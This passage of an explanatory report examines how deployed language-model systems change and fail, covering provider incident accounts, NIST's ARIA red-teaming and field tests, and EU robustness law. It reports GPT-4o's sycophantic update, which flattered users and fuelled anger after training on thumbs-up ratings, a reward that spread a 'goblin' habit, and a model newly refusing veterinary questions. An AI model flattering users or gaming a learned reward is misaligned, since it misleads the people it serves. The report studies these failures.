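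The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the flagged cases looks like a superficial change to a tokeniser. It also works only where a provider reveals probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. However, the strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely, and customers whose test results are out of date have much the same problem whether the weights or the servers changed.

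Studies have also found changes in a model's behaviour while its name stayed the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under the same identifier. By August the model had started refusing two veterinary questions. One component of its bias had halved while a related one hadn't changed, so a single summary score could have hidden the shift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point the model name used in that study at updated versions, so the change didn't break any commitment. The scores that Simpson and colleagues recorded on their insurance rules rose, also under an unchanged name.

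To recognise a real change in a model, a tester has to know how much its output normally varies. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected scores from several chatbots in two runs a day. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from the same day. After 25 days, most models' scores were still closer to their own earlier scores than to any competitor's. Mistral's scores moved further, mostly because its system changed once in the middle of the month.

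"Drift" can also mean how far a model's answer is from a reference answer, which is easy to confuse with change over time. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against answers approved by experts. The average deviation ranged from 47% for Claude to about 80% for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. The study measured deviation only once, so it doesn't show whether the models change over time.

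### OpenAI's flattering update

Some deliberate changes have effects that their developer did not expect. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

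OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, so the trial, like the training, could miss sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the test and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

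By Sunday, two days of monitoring, including user feedback, had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. Giving testers' impressions more weight will delay some good updates, because some of those impressions will be false alarms. That seems worthwhile for a product with several hundred million users.

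### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't know which update to suspect when users began to complain in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

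A faulty setting on 25 August occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, and some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The remaining bug was in an approximate method that the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. Under certain conditions, this method dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault, but engineers removed the workaround on 26 August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

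Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing bug was also hard to see at first because it affected so few requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, accuracy on a 1,000-question benchmark falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error on such a benchmark is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.95 points, which is larger than the drop.

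Users' reports were therefore the main signal, but they were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the failed conversations. The company opened an investigation only in late August. It reversed the faulty setting on 2 September, after eight days. On 4 September it corrected the routing, after 30 days, and removed the token-selection bug from one model. It removed that bug from another model on 12 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

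Anthropic switched to the exact method for finding the most probable tokens and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service. Testing the live service matters because a laboratory copy of the model wouldn't have had the routing error.

### Two accounts from 2026

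Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which is similar enough to test how much had improved. Users had again complained for weeks, and the company again found three causes:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the model kept working while forgetting why it had made its choices. The fix came after 15 days.
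- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own use of the product. It occurred only in stale sessions, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The delay also had a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

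Anthropic's 2025 faults were in the servers, while those of 2026 were in the product built on top. Continuous tests of the model service would probably have missed the later faults, so their occurrence does not show that Anthropic had learned nothing. But each set of new checks covered the layer that had just failed. Anthropic's later promises are broader. More staff will use exactly the version that customers have, every change to Claude Code's standing instructions will go through a wide set of tests for each model, and risky changes will reach users gradually.

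OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a less serious problem over a longer period. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The company was not concerned until use of the word increased further with GPT-5.4. Staff then compared groups of users and found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per reply about 78 times that of other replies. A training reward for nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned creatures like goblins, and the pattern had spread to replies without the personality.

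OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it also had the habit of mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but if a reward made a model slightly more careless about refunds, that carelessness could spread in the same way and would be much harder to measure.

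These accounts come from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish and have reputations to protect. The companies are still unusually candid about missed warnings, and outsiders can use the dates they give to compare one response with the next.

### Anticipate, monitor, respond, learn

Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, offers a way to compare them. The field studies how organisations such as hospitals and air-traffic control keep working under pressure, including why things usually go right. Hollnagel says a resilient organisation must know what to expect (anticipate), what to look for (monitor), what to do (respond) and what has happened (learn).

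An organisation can be strong in one ability and weak in another. OpenAI responded to the sycophantic update within days. Its staff had anticipated and discussed the danger, but the company hadn't monitored for it. Anthropic's engineers fixed the routing bug within about a week of the load change that made it conspicuous, but it had gone unrecognised for over three weeks before that. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, showed the clearest failure to learn, because it hadn't changed its deletion command after an earlier customer's loss.

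Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should recover from surprises and also become better at handling later ones. They call such systems *antifragile*, a term the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined for things that improve under stress. They want developers to keep exposing systems to rare events in controlled conditions after release, since a test passed once becomes less informative as the world changes.

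Jin and Lee base their argument on a *robustness gap*, the difference in actual value between the best policy and the one that looks best to a decision-maker with mistaken beliefs. Suppose the airline's managers expect to save €100,000 a month by automating refunds of any size, and €98,000 by automating only those up to €500. They have overlooked a rare fault that reduces the actual savings to €60,000 and €97,000. They choose unlimited refunds, so the gap is €37,000 a month. Jin and Lee show that the gap can't close as long as the managers overlook the fault, however much routine data they collect.

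The paper also calls such catastrophes inevitable in complex systems, which its mathematics doesn't establish. The theorem shows that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, somebody could hold a mistaken picture that leads to disaster, but it doesn't show that developers actually hold one. The more modest claim that no fixed set of tests can rule out such a mistake is enough to justify continued testing.

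### Who pays for the lesson?

A serious objection to learning from live failures is that the people who experience them supply information that will mostly benefit others, and nobody asks them first. This happened to Air Canada's grieving customer and to the car-rental businesses with no record of their bookings.

Jin and Lee respond to the worry that safety calls for caution rather than experiment. They argue that developers should keep the usual safeguards and seek out failures in simulations or small trials, where people can recover from them. This reduces the number of people harmed but can't bring it to zero, because the failures that matter most here are those nobody thought to simulate.

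A gradual release also protects fewer people than it seems to, because it mainly reduces the number harmed between the moment staff notice a failure and the moment they stop it. Suppose one in ten affected passengers complains and the airline's staff notice a pattern after five complaints. About 50 passengers will have been harmed by then, whether the release is fast or slow. To reduce that number, the airline has to make complaining easier or look for the failure itself.

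Nor does learning from users always make a system better. The sycophantic GPT-4o came about partly because OpenAI had trained it on users' reactions.

The objection is decisive where harm is permanent, because no later improvement makes up for a death or a missed funeral. Where harm is reversible, the developer can compensate the first victims. Anthropic took a modest step in this direction in April 2026, when it reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers. The airline could promise to honour whatever its assistant tells a passenger, which would also give it a strong reason to find mistakes early.

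### Legal deadlines for reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their accounts. For the most serious failures, three laws require developers to tell the authorities.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful general models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
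| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

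New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's ordinary one, but both depend on the developer recognising that it has an incident. A deadline wouldn't have helped during the weeks when Anthropic mistook its routing bug for normal variation in feedback. With only 72 hours, developers will often have to report an incident before they know its cause.

The laws also cover only serious incidents. California's covers events such as injuries caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. The European definition is wider and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights, but it applies only to high-risk systems. None of the three laws would cover the two Claude episodes, the goblins or an airline's wrong refunds. Most of what the public learns about everyday failures will therefore still come from voluntary accounts.

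### Reports from outsiders

Users and independent researchers found or confirmed several of these problems, but they have no dependable way to report them. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Outside monitoring also depends on what providers allow. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks on that platform. The requirement didn't apply to OpenAI's own service.

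Software security has long had better arrangements for reporting flaws than AI has. Many software companies publish an address for vulnerability reports, promise not to sue researchers who follow certain rules, and sometimes pay them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending this practice to general-purpose AI, with a standard report form, company programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and give researchers legal protection, and a shared channel that passes each report to everyone it concerns. The shared channel would be especially useful for AI because one flaw can affect models from several developers and the many businesses that build on them.

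A system for reporting flaws in language models would need good triage. Security researchers can usually reproduce a vulnerability, but a language model may not repeat a bad reply, so a useful report would state the exact prompt, the model name, the date, the number of attempts and how many of them failed. Developers would also have to separate real flaws from complaints about taste. Some reports would describe weaknesses that others could exploit before a fix is ready. Security researchers handle this by agreeing with the company to keep the flaw private for a period. The same approach could work for language models, provided the period has a fixed end, because businesses that rely on the model also need to know about the flaw.

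## What do official frameworks require and measure?

Incident-reporting laws apply only after a system has failed. Other official documents cover how well a system should cope with varied conditions and how to check whether it does. American work has focused on measurement, while European work has focused on legal duties.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tries to measure robustness in conditions close to everyday use. In November 2025, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues published an account of its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted at least one of three tasks: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), suggesting food that suited a person's diet (Meal Planner), and giving travel advice without inventing anything (Pathfinder). NIST chose these tasks as harmless stand-ins.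 For example, a plot twist represents private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark represents any false statement a model makes confidently.

NIST's pilot tested the applications in three ways, covering both natural variation and deliberate attacks. In *model testing*, the prompts came from a fixed script. The Meal Planner script includes a request for help making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, followed by versions for a vegetarian, a $50 budget, someone with a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and someone who wants the food as raw as possible. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people chatted with it until they had the information they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire.

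Seven annotators answered set questions about 508 dialogues. One question was whether the application had violated its guardrail, the rule about what it may and may not tell the user. NIST counts both releasing forbidden information and withholding permitted information as violations, so an application can't pass by refusing to discuss television at all. In the main set of annotations, the annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

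### How the index adds up

NIST combines the results in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, where "contextual" refers to real-world settings and users' expectations. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the index's structure, which they call a measurement tree. Individual answers form the lowest level, each converted to a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Each point above summarises the points below it.

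The published trees cover three applications, one for each task. They draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

| Score | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
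| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall index** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

For the Meal Planner application, annotators' answers to five questions about the scripted dialogues gave scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, and their mean is 6.30. The red-teaming score is the mean of the annotators' 3.74 and the testers' 3.05. At the top, the index takes the highest of the three test scores:

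overall index = max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30.

Taking the maximum prevents good results in one kind of testing from hiding bad results in another. A mean would have given this application 4.16. But a maximum depends entirely on one score, which may be the least certain. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high model-testing scores came from small samples, and the Meal Planner script has only eight prompts. Random errors also push a maximum upwards. If an application's true score were 3 in all three kinds of testing, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measured score would average about 3.85.

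The way scores are combined lower in the tree also affects the overall index. Greenberg and colleagues list the mean as the usual method at these levels, with the median as an option in field testing. The published figures for field testers' questionnaires fit the median. For the TV application, the testers' five scores were 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for spoilers. The median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the application's overall index from 4.29 to 3.55, and the top score would have come from red teaming instead of field testing.

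A score of 5.00 also sounds worse than it is. The questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 7, and the published figures are consistent with the conversion

risk score = 10 × (7 − rating) ÷ 6,

so 5.00 corresponds to a rating of 4, exactly in the middle. The testers were lukewarm about the TV application, but they didn't report that it had spoiled anything.

The tree gives equal weight to very different problems. In the Meal Planner's model testing, guardrail violations count for one-fifth of the score, the same as out-of-date information. Suggesting a peanut recipe to someone with a nut allergy is much more serious than quoting an old price. NIST says it intends to explore weighting.

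### What the pilot can't show

The pilot's scores can't be used to rank the three applications, because each application did a different task and the scores have no margins of error. Even with a shared task, the trees might not produce a ranking. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure have a *partial* order, in which one application counts as less risky than another only if its score is no higher at any point in the tree. Pathfinder had lower scores than Meal Planner in all three kinds of testing, but its annotators' score for guardrail violations in the field was higher (3.42 against 2.50), so neither tree would rank below the other.

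The index also reports only the level of risk under the worst of three conditions, so it doesn't measure robustness in the strict sense of how much performance changes when conditions do. Comparing the test scores shows the change, but its cause may still be unclear. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the Meal Planner did so much worse with the script than with field testers: the testers may have missed problems that the annotators saw, which would make the field score too favorable; the model may handle single scripted prompts badly; or the script may not resemble what people really ask, which would make the scripted score too unfavorable.

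ARIA's main contribution so far is a method that presents users' opinions, experts' judgements and scripted tests side by side. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki argues that AI systems are too complex to describe with a single number, and says that ARIA is not a certification programme.

NIST has since published guidance for organisations that want to run similar evaluations. NIST lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* dated 18 September 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a broader NIST draft, describes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals and covers language models and agents. NIST accepted comments on it until 6 October.

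### Goals without thresholds

These documents support NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The framework recommends that organisations show that a system is valid and reliable, document how far its performance extends beyond the conditions it was developed in, and show that it can fail safely outside the limits of its knowledge. It leaves the organisation, its customers and its regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

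NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adapts the framework to problems such as confidently stated falsehoods. Among other actions, it recommends not drawing conclusions about a system's general performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. This is good advice for an airline that has tried its assistant on twenty familiar questions, but it doesn't specify how many questions would be enough or what share the assistant must answer correctly.

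A voluntary framework can reasonably leave those numbers open, since organisations that want to manage their risks can choose strict targets and the rest can ignore the framework anyway. Leaving them open in a law causes more trouble, because companies need to know whether they have complied.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. The table summarises Article 15 and Recital 75, which is part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The full text of Article 15 is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

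| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | Systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life cycle |
| Article 15(2) | The Commission must encourage suitable benchmarks and ways of measuring |
| Article 15(3) | The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the measures used |
| Article 15(4) | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness |
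| Article 15(5) | Systems must resist attacks, such as tampering with training data |
| Recital 75 | Resilience extends to unexpected situations; one possible solution is a mechanism that safely interrupts operation |

Article 15(4) matters most for natural variation. It covers problems within the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems, which makes it particularly relevant to agents. For example, a failed search that returns an empty list to an agent is a fault in the agent's environment. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name) must take both technical and organisational measures. Having staff who can take over from a failing system would be an organisational measure.

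The same paragraph requires systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Suppose an employer's system recommends people for promotion and then learns from who was promoted. If it starts by rating part-time staff too low, fewer of them will be promoted, and the new data will seem to confirm the low ratings.

Recital 75 addresses unforeseen inputs more directly than the article does. As quoted by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, it suggests that a system could stop safely when it detects certain anomalies or when it is operating outside set limits. But recitals help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own. Under the binding text, robustness measures "may include" backup and fail-safe plans, so a company could choose other measures, provided that its system is still as resilient as possible.

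Article 15(3) requires companies to state accuracy but not robustness. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to describe the level of robustness that the provider has tested and users can expect. Without a common way of measuring robustness, two companies' descriptions may be impossible to compare.

### Which generative systems does the duty cover?

The duty depends on what a system is for rather than how it works. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes certain uses in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment.

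An airline's customer-service assistant would normally fall outside both groups, so Article 15 wouldn't have covered the Air Canada chatbot that misled a grieving customer, even if the case had arisen in Europe. If the airline used the same language model to rank job applicants, Article 15 would cover the ranking system. Companies that offer a general-purpose model as a standalone product have separate obligations under the Act, and Article 15 applies only once the model becomes part of a high-risk system.

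An employer that turns another company's general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can become the tool's legal provider, responsible for its robustness. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, the chatbot's original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the employer technical access for testing. But the original provider has no such obligation if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a statement would have to prove that the model is robust without being able to inspect it.

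The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. A system used only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A chatbot that explains a medical device's menus would probably be exempt, but one that recommends doses probably wouldn't. For some products, the Commission can limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where other European law gives at least equal protection.

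The European Union has moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation is treated similarly, so a generative system used as a safety component in an aircraft would get its robustness requirements from aviation rules that take the AI Act into account.

The European Union expects some of the remaining high-risk systems to be generative. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of technology that independent assessors may be qualified to examine. One code covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, including agents.

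### A later timetable

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15, were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation, adopted in July, postpones them.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
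| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Union says the main reasons for the delay include late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had agreed how to test for compliance.

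The exemption for existing systems could matter a great deal for generative AI because language models change often. If a company sells one unit of a hiring system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Neither the new article nor its recital specifies whether replacing the model inside a product counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a company could replace the part that most affects robustness and keep its exemption.

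### How Spain turns the duty into tests

AESIA's guide to robustness offers companies practical advice while they wait for the standards. It grew out of a Spanish regulatory sandbox, where companies and authorities try out the rules together, and it isn't legally binding. The guide describes a six-step cycle: set the requirements and measures, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the company returns to whichever step can correct the weakness.

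One of the guide's two running examples is a system that reads written reports and flags those it considers false. The more serious error is to flag a true report, because nobody may then deal with it properly. AESIA wants to know whether small changes of wording can cause this. The test works as follows:

1. Choose equal numbers of true and false reports from the data reserved for verification.
2. Assemble a broad collection of Spanish words.
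3. Make new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Compare the system's response to the new versions with its response to the originals.

The test changes ten words in a 200-word report. It requires few resources, is easy to repeat and is more specific than anything in Article 15. True reports, where errors matter most, make up half the sample.

The weakness is that a random replacement may change the meaning. If a report's account depends on three words, such as "not", a date and a street name, the chance that at least one changes is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The system might then be right to change its answer. Many other versions will be ungrammatical in ways no real person would write. Romanou and colleagues had experts check their perturbations for this reason, and a company using the Spanish test would be wise to check a sample too. The example also sets no limit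 on how many answers may change, so a company that found 8% of true reports switching to "false" would have to decide for itself whether that was acceptable.

AESIA adds a second check. The company builds a simple function that uses word frequencies to give the right answer for every report in a control group. It then compares the AI system's answers with the function's, both inside and outside the group. Agreement is mildly reassuring, but the function ignores word order and may fit the control group by accident. When the two disagree about a new report, the function may well be the one that is wrong.

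These tests concern *local* robustness, meaning stability around particular examples. In AESIA's example, a system should still recognize a car after the picture is rotated by five degrees. *Global* robustness is a guarantee for every valid input. AESIA wants companies to verify both for high-risk systems, but accepts that global guarantees are harder when the input features have no clear meaning. No one can currently give a useful global guarantee for a large language model with open-ended inputs. Global guarantees make more sense for limits enforced outside the model. For example, a company can guarantee that its payment program never pays more than €500 without approval, whatever the model writes.

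The guide's other example is a system that recommends employees for promotion when some of their data is missing. The system lists everyone with less information than average so that staff can fill in the gaps. It also produces an alternative ranking, using estimates of the missing values based on employees with complete records. Showing both rankings is sensible because staff can see how much the ranking depends on the estimates. But "less than average" is a poor threshold, since it could easily flag half the workforce.

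AESIA recommends that a system failing during use alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. It also wants the test and live environments to be identical or, failing that, mechanisms that can make them identical. The business using the system must also ensure its staff have enough training to recognise declining performance and report it to the provider.

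In both of the guide's examples, the system outputs a label or a ranking. A company whose system writes free text must still decide which property of the text should stay the same.

### The state of the standards

European companies will be able to show that they comply with the Act by meeting *harmonised standards*. Once the European Union has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. No such standard for robustness exists yet.

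AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", to become the main standard, but it is still unfinished and its series is being reorganised. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, keeps the old title and lists a draft edition for January 2027, but its summary describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a catalogue of standards, gives the title as "Transparency". Both sites list a separate Part 4 on accuracy, which DIN says began on 4 August 2026. It is unclear from these entries which part will contain the requirements for robustness. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management for the Act, as published and the trustworthiness series as still in development.

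The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of ways to assess robustness, and Europe has adopted it as a technical report. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region instead of testing a sample. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* lists the European version of Part 2 as still in development, with its latest step dated January 2023. Tamponi and colleagues expected Part 3 to add tests and measures.

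AESIA takes four properties from this series. *Stability* and *sensitivity* concern how much the output may change when the input does. *Relevance* concerns whether the right parts of the input drive the result. *Reachability* applies to agents and concerns which states an agent can bring about through its actions, including failures it must avoid. At PocketOS, a reachability analysis would have had to establish whether an agent working in the test environment could delete the live database.

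Formal proofs are much easier for some inputs than for others. The brightness of a pixel can vary within a small numerical range, and a proof can cover the whole range at once, but words don't vary in this way. If a test replaces any ten words in a 200-word report and has 10,000 alternatives for each, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible versions. Proof methods can avoid checking each version separately, but the computation they need grows quickly with the size of the network. In AESIA's promotion example, the company can't find a suitable formal method, so it uses statistics and experiments instead.

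### Are the rules too vague?

Article 15 sets no measures or acceptable limits, and Tamponi and colleagues find the existing standard on neural networks too general to supply them. They also point out that copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often work with other definitions. Companies then have to interpret the law themselves, and their choices may be arbitrary. With the Spanish test, for example, a company that found too many changed answers when 5% of words were replaced could instead report a test with 1% replaced, which would change two words in a 200-word report rather than ten. Both tests would be evidence of robustness, and Article 15 doesn't specify which is appropriate.

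General wording makes sense in the law itself because Article 15 has to cover systems as different as a program that ranks job applicants and one that controls an insulin pump. A limit on output changes that suits the pump could be meaningless for the ranking program. Numerical thresholds also go out of date quickly. A pass mark based on ARC-AGI-3 would have looked impossibly strict in the spring of 2026, but by the autumn the best models would have passed it easily with the right setup.

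General wording also helps with unexpected inputs. A fixed list of tests covers only the changes its drafters thought of, and companies have an incentive to prepare only for those. Under a duty to be as resilient as possible, a company can't excuse a foreseeable failure merely because it wasn't on the list.

These reasons support a general law but not general standards. In its request for standards, the Commission recognised that some sectors and uses might need their own specifications. In the Serbian standards institute's record of the draft, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the scope includes a method for adapting general requirements to particular applications. The newer summaries at DIN and StandICT.eu mention no such method and describe a document that isn't specific to any sector.

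Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would define terms and principles. Standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and help companies choose suitable tests. A public repository would hold benchmarks, good practice and lessons from sandboxes, and companies could add new methods as technology changed.

For a system that ranks job applicants, the general layer might require the provider to state what must stay the same, which changes it tested and how much variation it allows. A hiring standard could name the changes that matter, such as a different CV layout, a career break, a foreign qualification or a translated reference. The repository could supply test sets and replace them once developers began training on them. This would make it much harder for providers to pick an easy test, without changing the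 law.

The proposal's main problem is how long it would take. The general standards are so late that the European Union postponed the rules for Annex III by 16 months, and standards for each field would need even more specialists. A repository could take less time, but independent reviewers would have to check companies' contributions, since a company has little reason to propose a test that its own product fails.

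Sandboxes could supply some of the material sooner. Under the amended Act, every member state must have at least one running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. The Spanish guide is an example of what they can produce. If its word-replacement test were in a public repository, other companies could report how often the replacements changed the meaning, and reviewers could correct the test without waiting for a new standard.

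## How are anticipation, reflexivity and responsiveness assessed in organisations?

Standards and test sets for AI systems can't show whether the company running a system would cope with an event that no test set contains, so an assessor also has to examine the company. The terms *anticipation*, *reflexivity* and *responsiveness* come from research policy. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework for *responsible innovation*, which they defined as working together now to steer research and new technology with the future in mind. Besides these three dimensions, the framework includes a fourth, *inclusion*, which means giving a wide range of people a say, especially those whom a technology will affect. The table paraphrases the questions behind each dimension.

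| Dimension | Questions for an organisation |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | What if things turn out differently? Which effects are possible as well as likely? What can nobody know yet? |
| Reflexivity | What are we taking for granted? Would other people frame the problem as we do? Why are we doing this? |
| Inclusion | Who is taking part, who chose the agenda, and who is missing? |
| Responsiveness | What would make us change course, and would we be able to? |

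Stilgoe and his co-authors considered risk assessment alone too narrow for new technology. A risk assessor typically multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, but nobody can estimate either for a harm they haven't thought of. Even for known harms, the calculation doesn't settle whether a project's purpose is worthwhile, who gains from it or who should decide. Risk assessment also has a poor record. *REALIGN Toolkit* (De Togni, Catanzariti et al., 2026) cites research on how the people governing new technologies overlooked early warnings of long-term harm or dismissed some risks as irrelevant.

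### A balloon test that its own team cancelled

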